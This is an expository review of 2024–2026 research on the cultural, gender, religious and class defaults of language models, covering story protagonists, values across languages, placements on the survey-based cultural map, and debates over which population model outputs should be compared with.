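A user who never mentions a country may still reveal their name, by asking for help with an email or through a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested what models infer from a name. They took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries, began each conversation with "My name is [name]", and then asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals or traditions.

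Another model judged whether each answer favored the culture the name came from, and matched human judgments on 95% of a sample of 300 answers. Because answers can favor a culture even without a name, Pawar and colleagues subtracted that default:

effect of the name = share favoring the culture with the name − share favoring it without.

If 5% of answers favored Korea without a name and 50% with a Korean name, the effect would be 0.45. Llama's actual effects were between about 0.4 and 0.5 for Korean and Russian names. Some models' effects were slightly negative for Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names. Many names in those countries are also common elsewhere, which may make them weaker cues. Without any name, the suggestions drew most often on Japan and India, so Japan's popularity as an example extends to everyday recommendations.

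A person's name doesn't reliably indicate their culture. Someone called Olga may have grown up in Chicago and want ordinary dinner ideas. This study shows that a model may infer a culture from a name even when the user thinks the prompt doesn't specify one. Its questions covered topics like food and dress, so it doesn't show whether Olga would also get different advice about her marriage.

### Values in real conversations

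Invented dilemmas can't show how often such values come up in ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025 in which Claude's answer required judgment and not just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled each value that seemed to influence an answer, whether or not Claude stated it. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

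The labels included 3,307 different values. The most common were about service, led by "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations) and "professionalism" (22.9%). "Healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice. "Filial piety", the duty to honor one's parents, was one of many rare values.

This looks like the individualist pattern again, since "healthy boundaries" is the language of therapy and self-help and usually means limiting what other people may ask of you. But a count of values in conversations reflects both the model's default and what users ask for. Few users may have raised filial duty, and many may have asked how to set limits. Huang and colleagues compared tasks and the values users stated, not countries, so their results can't separate the two. They also found that in relationship advice Claude typically "reframed" users' values, acknowledging the concern while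 suggesting another way to see it.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), did compare languages, using 309,815 conversations in the 20 most common ones. After adjusting for task, topic and the values that users expressed, the study found Claude warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian might therefore get different impressions of its quality. None of the study's four scales measures whether Claude favors the individual or the family, so the results neither support nor refute the audit. The scales also capture only 15% of the variation in values, and The Decoder points out that a Claude model assigned the labels.

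*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in the United States and six Western European countries, found that religious and married people had more positive views of using chatbots for emotional support. So the people who seek this kind of help aren't necessarily the secular individualists whom the advice seems to suit.

### Whether advice should follow local values

One argument for local values is that if a few chatbots give the same advice to hundreds of millions of people, they could slowly move many societies toward one set of values that nobody chose. Advice can also fail to help if it ignores where the user lives. A woman who refuses a match may lose her home or her parents' support, and an adviser who assumes she can simply move out hasn't understood her problem. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found that models prefer Nordic and Germanic options when legitimate values conflict,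 and warns that their consensus-seeking style can seem naive or disrespectful elsewhere. It recommends guidance that suits the user's own values.

But a user's values may differ from the local ones. In the arranged marriage dilemma, the family has already told the user what most people around them think. The user is asking because they aren't persuaded, and a chatbot that repeated the majority view would add to the pressure. The risk is clearer in another of the ten dilemmas, where a doctor has recommended therapy for severe anxiety and the family is trying to prevent it. Advice matched to a national average would be least helpful to users like these, who most need a second opinion.

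National averages also hide how much people disagree. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as waiting for the host before eating or starting while the food is hot. Participants agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country. They may have agreed more about other countries because they knew little about them and deferred to the stated custom, which is itself a reason not to let outsiders define a country's norms. Indian and Brazilian participants were more willing to follow the preference themselves than to call it socially appropriate, so even an accurate account of a norm may not predict what people there would choose.

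Models given similar scenarios didn't always favor the individual. Llama, Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini followed the custom more often than the human participants did, and OLMo followed it less often. On average, models accommodated a personal preference least when both people came from the same country, and more when the person with the preference was a foreigner. These scenarios were mostly about etiquette and stated the custom outright, so models may behave differently when advising on whom to marry.

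Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) propose adapting models to individuals instead, because sorting people into demographic groups can stereotype them. Developers already tend to favor this approach. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude's guidance to preserve the user's autonomy. Critics could call autonomy an individualist value in itself, and the objection has some force, but respecting someone's decision is different from recommending independence. A user can freely accept an arranged marriage, and an adviser who respects autonomy should help with that too.

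Much of the disagreement disappears if a model uses local knowledge to describe the likely consequences of a choice without treating the majority's preference as the right answer. The model still has to decide how much weight to give the user's wishes when they conflict with a parent's needs, and it can't work that out from a survey average. It could also ask what the user wants before advising, although the audit's scale from collectivist to individualist has no score for a response that asks a question.

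## 2025 to 2026: gender, religion, family and class of characters left unspecified

The request "Write a story" leaves every attribute of the characters open. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave this request and four rewordings, such as "Please tell a story", to GPT-5.4-Mini, OLMo 7B Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used each wording 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the place "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories.

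The researchers chose these words because they were the most common, so the figure was bound to be fairly high. But stories written by people are far less repetitive. Word counts from 272,600 stories of similar length on a Reddit writing forum imply that at most 1.4% contain any of the eleven words. The difference is partly because the Reddit writers were responding to many different prompts, while the models were repeatedly given nearly the same one.

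Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between models, but the models differ more in the names they use than in their use of lighthouses. Most uses of Elias came from Gemini, nearly all uses of Mara from GPT-5.4-Mini, and nearly all uses of Elara from OLMo. Claude hardly used any of the three names, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The hero's likely gender therefore depends on the model. Across all four models, women's names account for 54% of the appearances of the eleven most common names the study lists. That figure includes side characters and leaves out rarer names, so it is only a rough guide to the hero's gender.

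### Class and place in the lighthouse stories

Hamilton and Mimno describe the setting that these occupations suggest as "idyllic, pre-modern". Blacksmiths and innkeepers are also common. Most of these characters have skilled or trusted jobs and probably modest incomes, and none of the eleven words suggests a factory, a warehouse or a call center. The implied class is roughly the respectable tradespeople of a small town, but this is an inference from job titles. The researchers did not record income, and a clockmaker in a story may be rich or poor.

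The stories seem less specific about country. Lighthouse, village and attic are the only locations on the study's longer list of 61 frequent words. There are lighthouses and villages all over the world, and people in many countries are called Elias, though many readers will picture northern Europe or New England. In one Gemini story, the lighthouse stands at the edge of the world and sends its signals to the stars. When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues required models to choose a place, the models often chose Japan or the United States, but a bare story prompt lets a model avoid the choice. Hamilton and Mimno did not count named countries, so we don't know how often the models left the country unspecified.

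Ordinary fiction can't be the direct source of the pattern. "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary novels and about 900 times as often in the generated stories. The researchers also searched OLMo 3's public training data. About 4% of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining contained at least one of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

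"Elara" was the most frequent of the eleven words in those training stories and is also the name OLMo uses most, so the examples may explain that choice. They don't explain the lighthouse, which appears almost 200 times as often in OLMo's output as in its training stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training against copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, leaves gentle tales like these as the safest option, but they have not tested this.

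### Women at work and male animals

The lean toward women is much stronger when the prompt includes an occupation. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The prompt required the character's full name, and software inferred gender from it. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5.

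The skew within each model was even stronger. In every model the median occupation was less than 20% male, compared with 47% for the same occupations in US labor data. More than half of the occupations were therefore over 80% female in each model, so the 35 are probably those that were over 80% female in all ten.

Talking animals show nearly the opposite pattern. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. The animal was feminine in 2.2% of them and masculine in 40.6%. In the other 57.2%, the model used "it" or repeated a phrase like "the bear". Of the animals given a gender, 5% were feminine.

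The researchers compared the models with about 1,300 people who had completed almost the same story. The last column below is calculated from the published figures and leaves out stories that give no gender.

| Writer | No gender given | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
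| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal. But the people wrote only about an animal going to a river, while the models' figures also cover farms, kitchens and stores. In the river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were feminine and 31.6% were masculine. People wrote feminine animals nearly five times as often as the models did in those stories, and also wrote more masculine ones. The people were mostly readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, and may not be typical.

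### Testing the explanations

Differences between models can't explain the contrast between workers and animals, because GPT-4o was in both studies and made most of the workers women and most of the gendered animals male. The tasks differ more, since an English writer can call an animal "it" for three sentences but can hardly do the same with a lawyer. Chen and colleagues also required a full name, which made it hard to leave gender unspecified. That requirement doesn't explain why so many of the names were women's, because women were still the majority, even among CEOs, when Zheng and colleagues asked only for a story or a character sketch.

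Chen and colleagues attribute the prevalence of female protagonists to fine-tuning and preference training, in which developers may have tried to correct old stereotypes about work. As a test, they ran the same prompts on GPT-2 XL, which predates these methods, and 82% of its protagonists were men. GPT-3's stories had also featured more men than women. The shift from men to women fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and older than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, so any of these differences could be responsible. A better test would compare the base and tuned versions of one model. Four of the ten models in the study have public base versions, but Chen and colleagues did not use them.

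In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that companies use neutral wording for animals to avoid gender bias and have nearly erased female characters as a result. This is in tension with one of the study's reasons for choosing animals, that developers had probably not built safeguards for them. A general habit of avoiding gender could still carry over from stories about people. But people also left the animal's gender out in 47% of their own stories, so much of the neutrality could be ordinary English usage.

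The study's own numbers also count against neutrality as the main cause. If neutrality were the main cause, the models that leave gender out most often should have the lowest feminine shares. Mistral fits this pattern, but OLMo leaves gender out most often and has the highest feminine share. GPT-5.1 was much less neutral than GPT-4o, but the proportion of feminine animals fell, so the extra gendered animals were all male. The evidence is clearest for dogs, which the models gave a gender more often than people did in the river stories. Only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs across all settings were feminine, compared with 12.7% of the dogs in people's stories.

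The hypothesis fits cats and birds better. People made cats feminine more often than any other animal, and both cats and birds leaned slightly female in the 300 popular children's books that Walsh had examined earlier. The models also avoided gender most with these two animals. In the river stories, 89% of the models' cats had no gender, compared with 53% of people's. Neutral wording therefore removes some of the characters most likely to be called "she". But even people made only 16% of cats feminine, so this can explain only a small part of the gap.

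A simpler possibility is that training exaggerates a preference already present in human writing. People chose "he" about three times as often as "she". If training squares those odds, they become nine to one, and the feminine share falls from 25% to 10%, close to the 8% in the models' river stories. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the choice of countries in most of the models described earlier. On this account, developers changed the gender balance in stories about working people but left the preference for male animals in place. Nobody has tested this either. A test would need stories about both workers and animals from base and tuned versions of the same model.

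### Agency and warmth in stories for girls and boys

Chen and colleagues found that ten models made nearly every occupation more female in their stories but kept much of the stereotypical order of jobs from most to least male. They ranked the 106 occupations by the share of men in each model's stories and compared that ranking with one from US labor data and one from people's ratings of how male each job seems. All ten models matched the ratings better, slightly for GPT-4o (a Kendall's tau of 0.57 against 0.54) and by a larger margin for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 against 0.34).

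Stories can portray men and women differently even when they include equal numbers of each. *Insidious by Design* (2026), which examines stories about characters with names such as Mthokozisi, describes the men's stories as centered on plans, projects and institutions. Stories about women, and about characters whose names could belong to either gender, centered on emotions and obligations to other people. The writing about women was sometimes better, but the women had less influence on the world around them.

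Muthukumarana and colleagues measured a similar contrast in their bedtime stories for daughters and sons. The table shows how often several kinds of words appeared per 1,000 words. The last column adjusts for differences between models, countries and storytellers.

| Kind of word | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (action and achievement) | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
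| Communion (care and relationships) | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

The pattern is consistent but small. Stories averaged just under 190 words, so the differences in agency and communion come to little more than half a word per story. A parent wouldn't notice this in one bedtime story, though a child might hear hundreds. Career words were over twice as common for sons, but the whole collection contained only 320. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with a ratio of agency to communion words about 50% higher for sons, compared with 16% on average.

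These counts are also an imperfect measure of what happens in a story. They matched readers' judgments much better for communion than for agency, and hardly at all for ability (a correlation of 0.04), so the evidence that girls get warmer stories is stronger than the evidence that boys get more capable heroes.

The prompts gave the child's gender but not the hero's. The word counts cover all the characters in a story, so they can't show whether a model gave daughters heroines and sons heroes or wrote the same hero differently for each child. Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside Llama 3.2 3B. They could easily read the child's gender from the model's activations, but swapping in activations from a prompt for the other gender changed the stories no more than random changes of the same size did.

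### StereoTales and prompts that ask for identity

Religion, marital status and migration rarely appear in short stories unless the prompt encourages them. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for them. In each prompt, they gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. They then listed thirteen topics, including religious beliefs, marital status, immigration status and education, and told the model to reveal some of them. Using 79 attribute values, 36 situations, 10 languages and 23 models, they generated about 650,000 stories.

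Three smaller models extracted the character's profile from every story. The researchers then calculated, for an attribute *a* given in the prompt and an attribute *b* that the model added,

lift = *P*(*b* | *a*) / *P*(*b*).

An association counted if it was statistically significant and its lift was at least 2. If 3% of characters across all professions are Jewish but 7% of those in finance are, the lift is 2.3, which meets the threshold even though 93% of the finance characters are not Jewish. A strong association means that a model combines two attributes unusually often, but the combination can still be rare.

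This left 1,580 associations. In Britain, 247 people rated whether these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. The table lists some that concern religion, family, migration or class.

| Given in the prompt | At least twice as common in the story | Models (of 23) | Rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | Yes |
| Manual work or a trade | Basic education | 23 | Yes |
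| Aged 30 to 44 | Married | 19 | No |
| Progressive politics | Single | 18 | Yes |
| Manual work or a trade | Christian | 18 | No |
| Heterosexual | Homeowner | 15 | No |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | Yes |
| Business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | Yes |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | Yes |
| Lives in a city | Childless | 5 | Yes |

The raters thought that low income and basic education often go together in real life, but they did not think the same of finance and being Jewish. It is more surprising that they rated the association between being heterosexual and owning a home as harmless, since it implies that the models made gay and bisexual characters homeowners less often.

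The lift also depends on the comparison group. The researchers specified each of the five sexual orientations equally often, so four-fifths of the characters in the homeowner comparison were not heterosexual. A lift measured against a realistic population would be different.

The associations also depend on the language of the prompt. Roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories in English, for example, often portrayed Latin American immigrants as having little education. Telling models to write with fairness and objectivity had almost no effect on the number of harmful associations, but telling them not to rely on stereotypes reduced it.

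Le Jeune and colleagues asked for details about religion and migration in the StereoTales stories, so these results don't show how often models mention either by default. Whether a character was cisgender or transgender was not among the thirteen topics, and the models rarely stated it, which fits the idea of markedness.

### Couples and parents

A love story has to include a couple, so it can reveal which genders a model pairs by default. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short, realistic love story about a nurse and collected 201 stories. Three other models classified the couple as a man and a woman 99% of the time and never as a same-sex couple. They read the nurse as female in 73% of judgments and male in 2%, and assigned no gender in the rest, perhaps because some stories didn't make clear which partner was the nurse.

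With no same-sex couples in 201 stories, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. Rios-Sialer then supplied the beginning of the story. When it began with the nurse and "his partner" at the altar, the judges found a same-sex couple 20% of the time, compared with 0.7% for "her partner". Both openings use "partner", so that word alone can't explain the difference. The model seems to associate male nurses with being gay. In some stories it still made the nurse a woman, despite "his".

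This is direct evidence of a heterosexual default, but it comes from one older model and one occupation. There is similar evidence from other tasks. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) reports a heterosexual bias in how models identify romantic relationships. *ProText* (2026) had models rewrite existing texts, including one in which Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband". A GPT model changed this to "her husband", evidently treating Eli as a woman because Eli has a husband. Problems of this general kind, including ones unrelated to couples, affected only 2.2% of the data in total.

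None of these studies counts how often an invented child lives with two parents, one parent or grandparents, so the belief that models default to nuclear families remains untested. The categories in StereoTales would miss much of this variation. They record whether a character is married and has children but not who else lives in the house, so they would not distinguish a three-generation household from a nuclear family.

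The most specific finding, from *Insidious by Design*, is that the father in stories about Black male characters has often died or disappeared before the story begins. The paper connects this to a long history of policy reports that blamed social problems on Black families. Missing parents are also common in all kinds of fiction, from folktales to superhero comics, so the finding depends on how much more often fathers are missing from these stories than from comparable stories about other characters.

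### Religion, class and age left unsaid

Religion mostly goes unmentioned, as in the answers to Zheng and colleagues' open prompts. The lighthouse stories are consistent with this, since the list of frequent places includes the lighthouse, the village and the attic but no church, mosque or temple. Some readers may still assume Elias is Christian, because his name is the Greek form of the prophet Elijah's.

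Characters often lack even a name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) covers 44,782 stories by 20 models, and 31% of the characters extracted from them had no proper name or only a role, such as "the baker". Many of the stories came from experiments designed to reduce repetition, so the figure doesn't purely reflect default behavior. Researchers who infer religion or ethnicity from names can't do so for these characters.

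Class is usually unstated too, as it was in most of Rooein and colleagues' bedtime stories. The occupations in the lighthouse stories are only weak evidence of class. StereoTales has much more information about income and education, but only because the models were prompted to provide it.

In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), only 24% of the stories stated the protagonist's age when the models weren't given one. To infer the protagonists' likely age, the researchers compared these stories with others the same models wrote about younger or older adults. On 21 of 22 factors, the stories with no specified age were closer to those about younger adults. Estimates based on careers and family relationships also pointed to young protagonists, and middle-aged ones were largely absent.

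The average difference in similarity was small, at 0.043 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The default may also depend on the prompt, since the Elias who tends the lighthouse at the edge of the world has been there for forty years. But the same comparison would work for other attributes. Researchers could compare stories that don't mention religion with stories about Christian, Muslim and atheist characters, or stories with no sign of income with stories about rich and poor ones. Similarity wouldn't prove that a character has an unstated faith, but it would show which group's stories the unspecified ones most resemble.

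## August 2026: disputes over what defaults should be compared with

Researchers have compared models' output with survey respondents, people in the same jobs, published novels and volunteers' stories, often without justifying the comparison. Two papers from August 2026 examined the choice of comparison. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether a model's survey answers are steady enough to compare with a country's. Zheng and colleagues considered which population a model's invented characters should resemble.

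### Twelve models and the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test in which Tao and colleagues had placed five GPT models on the cultural map. They put the same ten survey questions to twelve models, including AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text. They built the map from the 88 countries with data on all ten questions, and placed on it the ten models that had answered every question.

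| Model | Self-expression (+) or survival (−) | Secular (+) or traditional (−) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All ten models are in the self-expression half of the map. Their average position is only 0.39 from the reference point that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the earlier study, which they count as a successful replication. But the models are widely spread, and the typical one is about 2.1 from that point. On the other axis, six models are on the secular side and four on the traditional side. A traditional score isn't necessarily un-Western, since *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the United States as more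 religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, yet strongly self-expressive.

The question about homosexuality probably helps explain why all ten models landed in the same half. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, "always justifiable", every time they gave a number. A country's average can reach 10 only if everyone surveyed there answers 10, so a model that always gives the highest rating can end up more extreme than any real population.

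### The models without a position

Llama3.1-8B gave no usable rating of homosexuality or abortion under any of 30 prompts. AceGPT never gave one for national pride, and it answered the question about God only 4 times in 30. Nguyen and Ahmad blame safety training, which they say blocks answers to the questions that best separate cultures. A simpler explanation for the missing national pride ratings is that the question was "How proud are you to be your nationality?" and the prompts described the model as a person or a human being without giving it a nationality.

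The refusals also depended on temperature, which was zero for these two models in the main test. When the researchers ran one prompt ten times at temperature 1, AceGPT answered the national pride question five times and Llama answered the homosexuality question three times. Sampling might therefore have given AceGPT a position, but an unreliable one. Its five ratings of God's importance had a standard deviation of 4.67, so they were split between the two ends of the ten-point scale.

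Nguyen and Ahmad treat AceGPT as a test of the idea that a model's values come from its training text, since Arabic training should have moved it toward Arab countries. When they filled in the missing answer with the middle of the scale, AceGPT landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They don't endorse that placement, and a model without a valid position can't count for or against the idea. The three Qwen models are better evidence. Their Chinese developer trained them heavily on Chinese text, yet all three are on the self-expression side. However, like AceGPT, they answered only in English.

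### Is the Western lean a product of the questionnaire?

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the Western result more to the instrument, "a 10-question English-language probe", than to training data. If they are right, the Western lean should weaken when researchers ask more questions, use other languages or drop the questionnaire.

Atari and colleagues found the same lean with 262 survey variables, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found it with 63 questions in 11 languages, so the number of questions isn't the main cause. But the choice of questionnaire can still change which country a model's answers most resemble. According to *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), Masoud and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's survey matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

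The lean also appears in ordinary chatbot answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. About 70% of them allowed answers that differ along the two axes of the cultural map. A reply to a grieving user, for instance, can appeal to faith or say only that healing takes time. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one answer from each end of an axis and a balanced one. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the answers they preferred. They then collected answers from 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced answer each one fell on.

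In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of the people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. So the questionnaire didn't create the lean, but English seems to strengthen it. The study can't show which country a model resembles, because its midpoint is an answer the researchers chose, not a national average.

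*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* replaced the survey questions with 600 dilemmas. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. When asked the survey questions directly, Llama declined 10% to 30% of them, depending on the prompt, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. With the dilemmas, all three small models moved further toward secular and self-expression values.

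That result suggests the survey format can hide part of the lean, but the scoring may exaggerate it. The researchers converted the model's probability for each option into a position on the survey scale, so a model that is confident about a mild choice looks extreme. A person might also support elective holidays out of fairness to several religions. The wider evidence on format is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who corrected for the order and labels of the options and found that survey answers became almost random, and Kabir and colleagues, who found stronger cultural effects without fixed options.

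### How steady the answers are

Nguyen and Ahmad make a better case against treating a model's exact coordinates as meaningful. For every model and question they calculated

noise ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models,

where each spread is a standard deviation. GPT-4o's ratings of abortion had a spread of 1.03 across runs and 0.98 across wordings, while the average ratings of the models that answered had a spread of 1.46. The ratio is therefore 2.01/1.46, or 1.38. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of the 117 usable combinations (42%). GPT-4o was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and Qwen2.5-3B on none.

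The ratio measures whether a question can distinguish one model from another, not whether models as a group differ from most countries. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Western answer, the spread between them would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, even though the models clearly shared a lean. The finding that 42% of the ratios exceed 1 is therefore a reason not to rank models by how Western they are, but it is little evidence against a shared lean.

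Tone had a large effect on some models. The researchers rewrote the standard instruction in a friendly style and in a combative one that asked for direct, frank answers. Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.41 on the map, about the distance Tao and colleagues had found between GPT-4o and Taiwan, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both tones strengthened the models' existing lean toward self-expression and secular values.

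Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already compared this kind of noise with differences between countries, which is the more relevant comparison. They gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

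Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural traits predict the rest. They grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions and compared the result with the grouping from all six. The match was close to chance for the models' answers, but so was the match for the human data. This is a good reason not to call a model Western because of one trait.

Even when a model was told which country to answer for, another country's population was a better guide to that country's opinions on these questions. With a standard prompt, the distance between the model's answers and people's answers was 6.1 times the distance between the answers of people in different countries. With a prompt that software had optimized on half of the questions, it was still 1.9 times as large.

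How a model's answers are generated also affects how closely they match a country's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. He compared each model's answers with a country's by their mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect match. By this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009 and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning first and the software sampled its words at random, it was 0.022 from Americans, as close as some Western countries are to one another. When the software always took the most likely word, the same model was 0.188 away, further than any two countries he compared were from each other.

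Even a close match on averages can be misleading, because people's opinions are linked. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers was linked. On this measure, the countries differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95, but the Mistral model that had closely matched the averages differed from Americans by 1.62. The links between its answers were too strong and followed a different pattern from those between Americans' answers.

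### When a model may decline to choose

Khan and colleagues' clearest example tests a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons for eleven countries, using a four-point scale with no midpoint, and again found a ranking of nationalities. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

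They take this as a warning that the format can create a preference, though they don't consider cultural evaluations "fundamentally invalid". Both results may be accurate, since the four-point scale measured which way the model leans if it has to pick and the five-point scale measured whether it picks at all. Elicited identities differ from defaults in the same way, which matters a great deal for the population comparisons.

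### Whom an American CEO should resemble

The six models that Zheng and colleagues tested made 77% to 100% of their American CEOs women. Women make up 33.0% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and would make up 50% under an even split, so the models had too many women by all three standards. The choice of standard would matter for a model that made 33% of its CEOs women, because that share would match actual chief executives but fall well short of the share of women in the population.

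Their full benchmark, AP-Bench, has 51,840 outputs, half from open prompts and half from prompts that required an identity. It covers twelve places, including the United States, Brazil, Egypt and China, and six roles: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner.

According to Zheng and colleagues, a researcher has to make four choices before using any distribution as a target:

1. What the study evaluates and for what purpose. They evaluate the mix of characters across repeated generations, for stories set in the present-day world, and count each main character once.
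2. Whose representation counts. They choose the residents of the place that the prompt names.
3. How much weight each person or group gets. They give every resident equal weight, so a group's target is its share of the population.
4. Which data and categories supply the numbers. They mostly use censuses and large surveys, and leave out attributes for which a country has no suitable data.

The third choice is easy to overlook. The figures for religion in India have seven categories, so equal shares would make 14.3% of Indian characters Jewish and 14.3% Hindu, although Jews are close to 0% of the population and Hindus are 79%. The result also depends on how finely the source divides people. If it split "other religions" in two, the combined target for people in that category would rise from 14.3% to 25%. Weighting each person equally avoids both problems.

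### The case for residents over job holders

The second choice is the most disputed. Zheng and colleagues point out that the current mix of chief executives results from schooling, hiring, promotion, discrimination and other influences, and that job statistics can't show which of these a story should reproduce. An invented CEO isn't a sample from the workforce, and a story can portray the work accurately whatever the character's gender. They would accept job holders as the target for simulating a workforce or reconstructing a historical period.

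This is a convincing argument against using job statistics automatically, but a weaker one for using the resident population instead. It depends on the premise that a story set in the United States represents the American public. Zheng and colleagues adopt that premise openly and concede that the words "in the United States" don't imply it. They also concede that borders and migration have shaped the resident population, just as hiring has shaped the workforce.

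Using residents as the standard also has drawbacks. They include children and retired people, who may differ from working adults in ethnicity and religion. Zheng and colleagues say that a target based on people qualified for a role would need its own justification, but it might suit a story about a surgeon better. Their target is also the same for every job. A model that made half of its nurses men would get a perfect score for gender, but its output might puzzle a user who asked for a realistic hospital. And a prompt like "write a story about a doctor" names no place, so it has no resident population to match. A researcher would have to choose among the world's population, the speakers of the language and the model's users, and justify that choice.

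Part of the dispute goes away if researchers separate description from evaluation. Job statistics can show whether a model exaggerates a real imbalance, even if nobody thinks its stories should match the statistics. The same applies to comparisons with human fiction, such as the finding that people write female animals more often than models do. Zheng and colleagues note that using existing portrayals as a target would commit a model to repeating their history.

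### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To score the distance between a model's characters and a target, Zheng and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the model's distribution and *Q* the target, let *M* be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ *D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*‖*M*), where *D*(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log₂ [*P*(*a*) / *M*(*a*)].

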